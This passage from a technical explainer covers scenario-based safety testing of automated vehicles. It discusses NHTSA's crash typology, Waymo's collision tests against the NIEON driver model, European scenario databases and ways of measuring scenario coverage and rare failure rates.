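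Najm and colleagues wrote coding rules for 46 candidate scenarios, put them in a fixed order, and assigned each crash to the first scenario it matched. Scenarios defined by a cause, such as losing control or running a red light, come early in the order, and most of those that describe only how the vehicles were moving come later. If a car skids on ice into a stationary queue, the crash therefore counts as loss of control, even though it also matches a later scenario in which the vehicle ahead has stopped. Counting each crash only once prevents developers from claiming the same benefit twice. Two devices that each prevent 10% of crashes prevent 20% together if they act on different crashes, but only 10% if they act on the same ones.

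| Scenario | Crashes | Economic cost | Functional years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead has stopped | 975,000 | $15.4 billion | 240,000 |
| Loss of control without prior action | 529,000 | $15.8 billion | 478,000 |
| Turning at a junction without signals | 435,000 | $7.3 billion | 138,000 |
| Vehicle ahead is slowing | 428,000 | $6.4 billion | 100,000 |
| Leaving the road without prior manoeuvre | 334,000 | $9.0 billion | 270,000 |
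| Oncoming vehicles, neither manoeuvring | 124,000 | $6.4 billion | 206,000 |
| Hitting a pedestrian without prior manoeuvre | 39,000 | $4.0 billion | 144,000 |

Functional years lost are the years of life lost to deaths plus the years of capacity lost to injuries. A death counts as 42.7 years and a minor injury as 0.07. Ranking scenarios by years lost instead of frequency changes the priorities a great deal. The pedestrian scenario in the table ranks 27th by frequency but sixth by years lost, because its crashes average about 3.7 years lost each, compared with 0.25 for running into a stopped vehicle.

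These are functional scenarios, which are described in words, and police reports provide little of the information needed to describe them in numbers. For 65% of the vehicles, the records do not show whether the driver tried to brake or steer. A small difference in timing can also change which scenario a crash belongs to. In about half of the two-vehicle crashes with a stopped vehicle ahead, that vehicle had only just stopped, so an impact a moment earlier would have belonged to the scenario with a slowing vehicle.

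### A test case from NHTSA's 2018 framework

A list can also start from what the system must be able to do. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for NHTSA, surveys 24 planned or imagined ADS products and studies three kinds in detail: a traffic-jam system, a highway system and a driverless taxi. It lists the behavioural competencies these three would need, which are driving abilities such as merging or yielding to a pedestrian. Testers define a test case by choosing from each of the framework's four checklists, which cover manoeuvres, ODD conditions, responses to objects and events, and behaviour after a failure.

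One sample test is a lane change or low-speed merge at 15 mph on a straight road. The other traffic, the failure and the pass criteria in the version below are illustrative.

| Checklist | Entry |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Change into the left lane |
| Conditions | Straight, dry road in daylight, at 15 mph (6.7 m/s) |
| Object and response | A car approaches from behind in the left lane at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), and the ADS must leave it enough room |
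| Failure | None in the first runs, then a dead sensor on the left side |

Suppose the approaching driver must never have to brake harder than 2 m/s², and their car is closing on the ADS vehicle at 4.5 m/s. If the driver takes a second to react, the car closes 4.5 metres before braking and another 4.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 5 metres while slowing to the ADS vehicle's speed. The ADS may therefore pull out only if the gap is more than about 9.5 metres. The test also needs a time limit for completing the lane change, because otherwise a system that never left its lane would pass every run.

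Thorn and colleagues list several kinds of acceptable response for the run with the failed sensor. The system might rely more on its other sensors, slow down, give up certain manoeuvres, hand over to a person, stop in its lane or pull out of traffic. In this run, the sensible choice may be to keep driving without changing lanes. The crash typology has a scenario for vehicle failure, but it concerns parts such as tyres and brakes, since the cars people drove in 2004 had no lidar.

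Combining items from the checklists multiplies the number of test cases, just as combining parameter ranges does, even before anyone has chosen a speed or a gap. Thorn and colleagues offer their procedures as preliminary samples, so a developer still has to decide which combinations to test and what counts as passing.

### Where Waymo's scenarios come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the collision tests Waymo runs on the automated driving system (ADS) in its taxis. Waymo calls the road user whose surprising action creates a conflict the initiator, and the one who has to react the responder. The initiator is not always legally at fault. The tests cover only conflicts in which the ADS is the responder and all its equipment is working.

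The engineers start with a description language that has terms for types of road user, their starting and ending positions, traffic controls, road features and manoeuvres. They combine the terms into possible encounters and delete those that cannot occur in the ODD or cannot lead to a conflict. For example, two vehicles approaching from opposite directions will not meet if both turn right. They then add circumstances that make an encounter harder, such as a steep hill, a low sun or an object that hides a pedestrian.

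Waymo's engineers compare this list with national crash databases to confirm that it includes every known type of crash. For speeds and accelerations, they also use video studies of everyday driving, dashcam recordings and data from Waymo's vehicles. These sources record the seconds before a conflict in more detail than police reports do.

When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its engineers compared the areas. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and people on scooters and skateboards sped past at close range 17 times as often. The engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider leaves a crosswalk and enters the car's path, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. NHTSA's typology would put most of these scenarios under the same two headings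 for pedestrian crashes.

Waymo then compared the database with events from its test driving. The reviewers took 419 events in which the test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted that the ADS, as responder, would otherwise have collided. The database had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Kusano and colleagues stress that the database already covered most of the events, but a quarter is a large gap for a database that Waymo had already used to launch a service elsewhere. Waymo added the missing scenarios. To learn how many others remained, it would have to compare new events with the enlarged database.

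### Staging and simulating the conflicts

Most of the scenarios began on a closed test track. Staff rehearse with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. They mark the last point at which the ADS vehicle must brake and a line that other road users must not cross. They then perform the scenario and record the sensor data. Engineers can later shift the positions or speeds of the other road users in the recording to turn a safe run into a near-collision. Mannequins replace people where the risk is too great. When a scenario is too fast for the track or needs something the track lacks, such as a light-rail train, engineers also simulate the sensor data.

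Every scored run takes place in simulation, where the software drives through a recorded or artificial scene. A simulator could give the software unrealistically long to compute, so the engineers set each software module's delay to the 95th percentile of its delays on the road. When they repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores usually varied by less than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group.

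To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track before each launch. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it did not brake sooner. Because the ADS must be allowed to hit its target, these checks use soft dummies, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. The checks therefore provide less direct evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios.

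### The pass mark

The ADS has to do at least as well as a reference driver model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model represents a driver who is sober and never looks away from the danger, which no human manages all the time. For San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo ran over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across from the side. In each group, the ADS must have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events with a high risk of serious injury. The same condition applies to all the vehicle scenarios combined, and to all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined.

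The threshold for a serious-injury event is a predicted chance of serious injury of 5% in a collision between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, and 1.5% for a child pedestrian.

Kusano and colleagues report that the ADS met the criterion, but they give no scores for the groups. Good results with cars cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians, but within a group, the ADS can hit someone NIEON would have avoided and still meet the criterion, as long as it does better in another scenario. The groups also don't reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road, so the results don't predict a crash rate.

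The engineers check that the scenarios are hard enough to distinguish good drivers from worse ones by running NIEON with several response times and comparing the collision rates. If a slower NIEON does not collide significantly more often in a group of scenarios, they add more scenarios to that group. This avoids filling the test with scenarios that all drivers pass or all fail.

NIEON takes over only when a conflict begins, at the speed and position the ADS has chosen, so the benchmark depends on how the ADS was already driving. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it braked early, where the old one had passed close by the pedestrian. The change also affected when NIEON began to react, and relative to NIEON the new release was only one collision worse. Waymo accepted it as the more cautious driver. However, the comparison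 would not penalize an ADS for approaching a crowd too fast, because NIEON would start from the same speed, so other tests have to catch that mistake.

### How NIEON's response time depends on surprise

Models of human drivers often use a fixed reaction time. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that no single value fits every situation. They cite a review of experiments in which a car ahead brakes, where average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Differences between the situations, especially how closely the driver was following, explained 88% of the variation. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the response time. A driver on a main road may see a car approaching on a side road long before realising that it won't give way.

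Engström and colleagues' answer is to start the clock at the first surprising evidence. A driver begins with a belief, such as that the car ahead will carry on, and observations that don't fit this belief gradually change it. When the belief in a conflict reaches a threshold, the driver brakes or swerves. One measure of the surprise in an observation is

surprise = −ln(probability that the driver had given it).

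An event has a surprise of 0.7 if the driver thought it had a 50% chance of happening, and 3.9 if the driver thought it had a 2% chance.

The following numbers illustrate how the evidence accumulates. Suppose a driver gives a 2% chance that the car ahead is braking, which is odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. Every tenth of a second the driver sees the car ahead grow larger, and each such observation is L times as likely if it is braking as if it is not. After n observations,

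odds of braking = 0.0204 × Lⁿ.

If the driver acts at 90% certainty, the odds must reach 9. With L = 3, this takes six observations, or 0.6 seconds. If the car ahead is closer and its image grows faster, L might be 10, and three observations are enough. A driver who waits for 99% certainty needs eight observations with L = 3. Waiting longer reduces needless braking but leaves less room when braking is necessary.

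Waymo's working version is simpler. For each type of conflict, its researchers define what the driver at first expects, what surprising alternative is true, when the surprising evidence starts and when it ends. The time between the start and the end is the ramp-up time, and a straight line fitted to real crashes and near-crashes gives

response time = a + b × ramp-up time.

With illustrative values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.7, the response to a car that shoots out from behind a building, with a ramp-up time of 0.3 seconds, comes after 0.6 seconds. The response to a car that takes 2 seconds to drift across the centre line comes after 1.8 seconds. Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering a, and it uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. At 30 mph, a vehicle that responds 0.2 seconds sooner travels 2.7 metres less before responding.

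NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in about 0.3 seconds. The simulator also runs one version where NIEON brakes while swerving left and another where it brakes while swerving right, and scores NIEON on the best of the three outcomes. A human would have to choose without knowing the outcomes, so this makes the pass mark stricter.

Researchers are still studying how people make that choice. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, designed a driving-simulator study of evasive manoeuvres because earlier experiments had mostly measured only their timing. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) reports that drivers facing an oncoming car tend to wait before acting, and that the length of the wait depends on the time left, their uncertainty and the ways out they see. A response line fitted to rear-end conflicts might therefore fit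 head-on ones badly. Waymo uses additional data to fit other types of conflict, but researchers outside the company would need those fits to judge how humanlike NIEON is.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published the clearest public comparison of the ADS with NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and obtained records for 92, of which an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91. They then excluded road users that the ADS could not replace, such as vehicles towing trailers, and those on roads outside its ODD, such as roads with speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes with 91 roles for the ADS to take, 52 as initiator and 39 as responder.

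| Role | Simulations | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | Avoided all | Not applicable |
| Responder, all cases | 39 | Avoided 32 (82%) | Not compared |
| Responder, urgent action needed | 16 | Avoided 12, cut serious-injury risk by 93% | Avoided 10, cut serious-injury risk by 84% |

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, and software can avoid many such crashes without any difficult manoeuvre by obeying signals and speed limits. When the police could not establish which driver had run a red light, the researchers also assumed it was the one the software had not replaced.

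Going by the figures, the ADS avoided 20 of the responder crashes by ordinary driving, before they became urgent, and 12 by hard braking or steering. In three others, another vehicle hit it from behind, and in the remaining four it failed to avoid the collision. NIEON has results for only the 16 urgent cases because it copies the ADS's driving up to the emergency and models only the response.

The comparison with NIEON is more informative than the 82%. Every crash in the sample is one that the original drivers failed to avoid, so almost any competent replacement would do better than they did. NIEON was tested on the same crashes and avoided 10 of 16, two fewer than the ADS. That difference is consistent with a real advantage for the ADS but could easily change with another 16 cases. SAE International published the study again in April 2026 as a technical paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness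 of an Automated Driving System* (2026), with the same figures.

### Mistakes that only machines make

A list made from human crashes covers the mistakes that humans make, but an ADS may make different ones, such as braking for a shadow or misreading a temporary road layout that a learner driver could handle. General Motors anticipated something similar in an older list of 44 crash types, which Najm and colleagues reproduce. Its last entry, "New", covers crashes that might not have happened without a new safety technology, though these could not be described in advance.

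The pattern of human crashes may also give too much weight to situations that automated vehicles handle well. In NHTSA's typology, losing control and leaving the road, each without a prior manoeuvre, account for 27% of the functional years lost. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reported no road departures or collisions with fixed objects, in data that Scanlon and colleagues say cover 6.1 million miles from 2019. This is limited evidence, because human drivers could also have had no such crashes over that distance. Scanlon and colleagues cite a rate of about one police-reported crash per half-million miles, which gives about 12 crashes over 6.1 million miles. If 14.5% were of those two types, as in the typology, human drivers would have had fewer than two on average, with a 17% chance of none.

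Waymo's choice of difficulty widens the gap. The engineers avoid filling the test with conflicts that NIEON handles easily, so it has few situations that an ADS might fail but any attentive person would handle. Kusano and colleagues reply that Waymo looks for such failures through other programmes, including hazard analysis, separate tests of the sensors and hardware, and "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of recorded traffic. Failures found there or on the road can become new collision tests. The team decided against using a search algorithm to find new scenarios that each release would fail, because a changing test would make releases hard to compare.

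The division of labour is reasonable, and Waymo had described collision testing as only one of several programmes in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). But the division means that passing the collision tests provides little evidence about mistakes peculiar to machines. Evidence about those mistakes comes from other programmes, for which Kusano and colleagues give no results.

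Another weakness is that the other party in a reconstructed crash follows its original path whatever the ADS does. A real driver might brake on seeing the ADS vehicle brake, which would prevent some of the simulated collisions, or swerve the same way and cause new ones. NIEON is tested against the same fixed path, so some of this error cancels out in the comparison, but not when NIEON and the ADS make different manoeuvres.

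The collision tests also ignore later crashes involving bystanders, such as a third car hitting the ADS after it swerves into the next lane. Kusano and colleagues left these crashes out because they would have to estimate how other people would behave. Engström and colleagues suggest that models of human response times could supply that behaviour in simulations. These models already set the tests' pass mark, and they might eventually make the other road users more realistic too.

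### The US rulemaking of 2026

Waymo chose its own scenarios, groups and response times, and no federal rule required it to pass these tests. NHTSA has begun work on a common standard through a rulemaking called "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists it at the pre-proposal stage, with an advance notice seeking public comment scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA expects to identify behavioural competencies and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The agenda lists the rule as deregulatory because a national approach would spare developers from having to comply with differing state laws.

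NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. In July 2026, it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to gather data and develop a national standard, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Its plans included updated guidance for developing and deploying automated vehicles.

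Competencies can cover failures that a crash typology leaves out. Morrison has told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. A self-driving taxi that blocks a fire engine may do serious harm without hitting anything, so the incident never appears in a crash database. A regulator can still write a test that requires the taxi to clear the road.

Giving manufacturers certainty about a test also makes it easier for them to tune their software to it. The remedy proposed for Regulation 157, having the testing authority pick the exact values, would reduce both the certainty and the ease of tuning. NHTSA also plans to choose metrics that predict and track the safety outcomes for each competency. It could use them to check whether vehicles that pass a merging test have fewer crashes when they merge, and revise the test if they do not.

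## Scenario databases and how coverage is measured, from PEGASUS to SUNRISE

Waymo built its scenario database for its own cars, whereas publicly funded projects in Europe have tried to give the whole industry a common method and, more recently, common access to scenarios. The German PEGASUS project established scenario-based testing in simulation, supported by trials on test tracks and roads, and introduced a scenario database. Its successor VVM, coordinated by Bosch and BMW, extended the approach to city traffic and to the design of the system. The EU's SUNRISE project connected databases run by different organisations and reviewed ways to measure the quality of their contents.

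The projects follow roughly the same steps. Engineers describe the road and traffic in layers, extract scenarios from recorded driving, and fit probability distributions to the scenarios' parameters. They then pick concrete cases, run them in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and judge the results. Engineers can miss a dangerous situation at any of these steps, so they also need to measure how much their scenarios cover.

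### Six layers for describing a situation

PEGASUS described scenarios in six layers, which Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein list in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (2024). The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Layer | Example for a motorway cut-in |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Two lanes, lane markings, speed limit signs |
| 2. Roadside structures | Crash barrier |
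| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks that narrow the left lane |
| 4. Dynamic objects | The car that cuts in, a lorry behind |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, low sun |
| 6. Digital information | A speed limit received by radio |

An engineer can keep the cut-in in layer 4 and add or remove the roadworks in layer 3, which gives two scenarios that differ in one known respect. The layers also help reviewers look for gaps in a catalogue. Glasmacher and colleagues point out that catalogues compiled by experts are hard to check for completeness, because they don't formally set out the assumptions and reasoning behind them. A reviewer who used the six layers as a checklist would soon notice that a catalogue had no roadworks, but could still fail to notice that it lacked the mattress that slides off a car's roof, because layer 4 would already contain many other moving objects.

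In a position paper, VVM (VV Methods, 2024) proposes reducing the possibilities to a set of logical "core scenarios". The set should be as small as possible, have no overlaps and represent the ODD completely enough for its purpose. VVM claims to have a formal proof that the method can generate a sufficiently complete model of the ODD. The proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about what the ODD contains, so I find a later step more persuasive, in which engineers compare real driving with the core scenarios and look for anything that doesn't fit.

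### Extracting scenarios from recordings

The Dutch research organisation TNO runs StreetWise, a database of scenarios extracted from recorded driving. TNO designed it to provide statistics on how often each scenario occurs and how complete the set is (TNO, 2024). *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) shows how scenarios are extracted from the highD motorway recordings.

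The study treated each of 109,986 recorded vehicles in turn as the one under test and assumed it could detect others up to 100 metres away. Software identified what each vehicle was doing, such as keeping its lane, changing lane or slowing down, and searched for combinations that define a scenario category. For example, it recorded a cut-in whenever another vehicle changed lane and ended up directly ahead of the tested vehicle while the tested vehicle kept its lane. The search covered ten categories and found about 237,000 scenarios, including 102,308 cases of following a vehicle at steady speed, 2,992 cut-ins and only 819 merges into a gap between two vehicles.

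One organisation's recordings rarely include all the weather, roads and driving habits that a system may meet. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how SUNRISE addresses this with a common interface through which developers can search several databases at once. Each database keeps its own structure and format, and its owner only has to build a connection to the interface. A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of coverage and representativeness, and records that let others repeat a search.

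### Fitting the distributions

A scenario's exposure is how often it occurs, per hour or per kilometre. The highD recordings contain 2,992 cut-ins in more than 40,000 km of driving, or about one every 13 km. Engineers also need to know how the gap, the speeds and the other parameters vary from one cut-in to the next.

The simplest method assumes a bell curve for each parameter and treats the parameters as independent. It needs little data but can misrepresent traffic badly. Gaps of 5 metres are common in a jam and rare at 130 km/h, but a model that treats gap and speed as independent produces them equally often at both speeds. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each recorded value and adds up the bumps, lets the data determine the shape of the distribution, but it needs far more data as the number of parameters grows.

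The fitted distribution can also help decide which collisions are "reasonably foreseeable", the term in UN Regulation 157. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the SUNRISE review of metrics, describes a method that counts parameter values as foreseeable if they lie within a range that captures 99% of the distribution. With one cut-in every 13 km, a car would meet one outside that range about every 1,300 km. Some of these would be unusually easy because the gap is very long, but the range also excludes the shortest gaps, which are the most important for safety testing.

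### A million cases or a hundred

With ten values for each of its six parameters, the cut-in from the opening section has a million concrete cases. If each simulation takes ten seconds, running them all takes 116 days on one computer or under three hours on a thousand. Running them all on a test track, at ten minutes each, would take 19 years of continuous driving.

Pairwise testing needs fewer runs than testing every combination of values. It requires every value of each parameter to appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. With six parameters of ten values each, any two parameters have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, and a run contains only one of them, so the test needs at least 100 runs. Each run also contains one pair of values for each of the other 14 pairs of parameters, so a well-arranged set does not need many more than 100.

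Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three particular values at once. Suppose the car can handle a short gap and a large speed difference together on a dry road, and either one alone on a slippery road, but crashes when all three coincide. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, so testing every triple would take at least 1,000 runs. A set of 100 runs covers at most a tenth of those combinations, and at most 1% of the combinations of any four parameters. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, developers usually measure coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three.

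Counting one factor at a time makes full coverage very easy to reach. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the speed of the car, the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist, the angle of approach, the distance and the moment of appearance. They divided these into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, and defined their coverage index as the average share of values tested:

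coverage = (7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 100%.

The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, of which 1,000 runs could test at most 7%. Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for an index of 100%, because no parameter has more than nine values. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is a more informative figure.

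### Estimating a rare failure rate

A grid treats all cases alike, but to estimate how often a system will crash, engineers have to take account of how common each case is. Drawing cases at random from the fitted distribution does this, but most of the runs are then easy. Importance sampling draws difficult cases more often than they occur and gives them less weight in the result:

estimated failure rate = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N) / N.

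Here f is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight w is the probability that the case occurs on the road divided by the probability of drawing it in the test.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is hard, and the system crashes in 5% of the hard ones and in none of the others. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or one crash in 20,000 cut-ins. A test of 10,000 ordinary random runs has a 61% chance of producing no crashes. It takes 500,000 runs to see about 25 crashes, which gives an estimate of the failure rate with a standard error of 20%.

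Now suppose that engineers make half of the runs hard. A hard run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and an easy one a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 runs, about 500 are hard and 25 of them end in a crash, so the estimate is

25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000, again with a standard error of about 20%. The number of runs has fallen by a factor of 500.

The saving depends on knowing which cases are hard. If a single easy run ended in a crash, its weight would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it 41 times as high. Completing 500 easy runs without a crash is weak evidence that easy cases are safe. By the rule of three, it only rules out a failure rate above 0.6%, or 120 times the estimate. Engineers would need about 60,000 easy runs without a crash to lower that limit to the estimate itself, one in 20,000. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed share of hard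 cut-ins, so if they are twice as common as the recordings suggest, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

Subset simulation finds the hard cases in stages. Engineers might first sample ordinary cut-ins and keep the most dangerous tenth, then generate variations of those and again keep the most dangerous tenth. After four stages, the remaining cases are about as rare as one in 10,000 ordinary cut-ins. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented research of this kind to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques and saw the large number of parameters as the main obstacle.

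### From a scenario to a verdict

ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, sorts scenarios by the part of the driving task they make difficult. According to de Gelder and colleagues, its categories include perception, planning and control. The same cut-in might test perception if a low sun blinds the camera, planning if a third car blocks the way out, and control if the road is wet. An engineer who varies only the cut-in's gaps and speeds would test mostly planning.

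A scenario needs pass criteria and a platform to run on before it becomes a test. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (BSI, 2025), gives a procedure for turning scenarios into tests for systems at Level 3 and above. Each test case must have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, also includes criteria such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and methods for choosing which tests to run first.

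In the SUNRISE framework, engineers assign each test to a simulator, a laboratory rig with real components or a proving ground. Very dangerous cases may have to stay in simulation, and very complicated ones may be impossible to stage on a proving ground. Op den Camp and de Gelder distinguish three kinds of requirement for judging the results. Each run either passes or fails a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance. A general requirement, such as causing no foreseeable and preventable collision, also needs an argument about which collisions are foreseeable and preventable. For a soft requirement, such as keeping a stable course to avoid confusing others, the manufacturer shows how the system behaves and the authority can check samples.

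Engineers can combine many results into one figure by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the chance of a crash and the expected harm, then adding up the products. If a cut-in happens every 13 km and one in 20,000 ends in a crash, the system in the example would crash about every 260,000 km from cut-ins alone. Engineers can then compare the total risk with that of human drivers or an older system. Scenarios missing from the database add nothing to the sum, so gaps make the system look safer than it is.

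### Two questions about coverage

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp distinguish between whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. For example, scenarios could cover everything relevant in a thousand hours of sunny motorway driving but include no rain, which may be part of the ODD.

For the first question, they label each scenario with tags such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane", and check whether each tag appears in at least n scenarios of each category:

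tag coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

N is the number of scenarios with a given tag in a given category, and the sum runs over every combination of tag and category. Taking the smaller of n and N prevents 100,000 ordinary examples from making up for a missing rare one.

They used 18 tags and ten categories, which gives 180 combinations. Every combination had at least ten scenarios, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, their counts give 96.6%, because nine combinations fall short. The rarest, with 12 examples, is a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle changes lane to the right. None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or the shape of the road, so the 100% does not show that the recordings cover a motorway ODD that includes rain.

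For the second question, de Gelder and colleagues propose three measures:

time coverage = Σ min(n, M) / (n × number of moments),

actor coverage = relevant road users who appear in a scenario / all relevant road users,

actor-over-time coverage = average over relevant road users of (moments in a scenario / relevant moments).

M is the number of scenarios under way at a given moment. An actor is another road user, and engineers decide which actors are relevant, for example all those within 50 metres. If a car is within 50 metres for ten seconds but part of a scenario for only six, it counts fully towards actor coverage but only 0.6 towards actor-over-time coverage.

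At least one scenario was under way in about 75% of the recorded moments. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise time coverage to 100%. Actor coverage reached 100% only for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. At 15 metres, some vehicles were not covered, typically the second car ahead in a traffic jam. Coverage fell much further when the researchers included vehicles in other lanes or behind.

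A low score can therefore help engineers find a missing category, but a high score is harder to interpret. Two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would give 100% time coverage but be useless for testing. False scenario detections also raise the score. Adding more precise categories creates more combinations of tag and category to fill, so improving the set of categories can lower the score for coverage of those combinations.

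### What a percentage requires

The 2025 SUNRISE review puts coverage alongside five other kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains all the necessary information | A cut-in without a speed is incomplete |
| Criticality | How dangerous a scenario is | Time to collision |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD or of the possible tests a set represents | Share of tags with enough scenarios |
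| Diversity | How much scenarios differ from one another | Distance between two cars' paths |
| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs | Cut-ins per hour |
| Complexity | How difficult a scenario is for a driver or system | Number and unpredictability of road users |

De Gelder and colleagues group coverage measures by whether they give a percentage and whether 100% is achievable. One measure counts the different sequences of manoeuvres in a set of recordings and gives no percentage. The count should level off as recordings are added, but nobody knows at what number. Another measure estimates that limit from a curve and gives a percentage, which reaches 100% only with infinite data. Measures that can reach 100% calculate how much of a predefined list of tags, regions or parameter values is covered.

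A percentage is easier to use as a target, and de Gelder and colleagues cite an argument that a useful measure should be able to reach 100% in practice. But the measures that can reach 100% depend on the list being complete. The curve that never reaches 100% is less convenient but leaves room for scenarios that nobody has listed. Low percentages also need interpretation, since a set may have no scenarios with rain in tunnels because it doesn't rain there.

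Some coverage measures are based on the system's internal activity instead. One is neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that become active during testing. It may reveal that the tests never used part of the network, but it can't always distinguish between traffic situations, because two quite different ones can activate the same units.

### Comparing simulated traffic with recordings

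Mühlenstädt and Bause measure coverage with the traffic networks from the opening section, in which road users are nodes and their relations are links. They defined 18 small patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, and used software to find them in 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes overall.

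The comparison revealed gaps in the simulated traffic. A vehicle leaving the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but 0.3% of the simulated ones. Following one vehicle while overtaking another appeared in 15.2% of the recorded scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. Even where a pattern was common in both, the simulation had too few vehicles at some speeds. A developer could have run the 2,050 scenes without a collision and still learned almost nothing about how the system handles some everyday situations.

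Hand-made patterns miss whatever their designers did not think of, so Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to represent each scene as a point, with similar scenes close together. A recorded scene far from every simulated one is a candidate for a new test. The network can compare scenes only by the features it receives, which include the type and speed of each road user but not the weather.

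Sorting camera recordings takes more work. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) starts from 95 conflict types that researchers defined for a large US study of everyday driving. People label a small number of ten-second clips. A model that processes images and text learns from these clips and labels many more, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce those labels. The small model needs little computation because it uses features that the car's perception software has already computed. This may also be a weakness, because the features may contain no trace of a pedestrian the software failed to detect.

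The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review still had no settled coverage target. They did not know what level of coverage was achievable, how to measure it meaningfully, or how it relates to safety. They were a small sample from one company, but they had access to large databases and simulators. The review also searched for research on testing end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles most of the processing from sensor input to driving. Of the 17 studies selected, 16 generate critical scenarios and only one deals with whether testing is complete.

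### Known and unknown hazards

Another standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise even when no component is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but mistakes a white trailer for the sky. The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains.

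| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cut-in that the system handles | A cut-in in fog, where engineers have found that it brakes too late |
| Unknown | An unlisted situation that it would handle | An unlisted situation in which it would crash |

The classification depends on the system. For example, a cut-in in fog may be hazardous for a system that relies on cameras but harmless for one with radar. Testing can move a scenario from the bottom row to the top. Engineers can then redesign the system or restrict its ODD so that the scenario is no longer hazardous.

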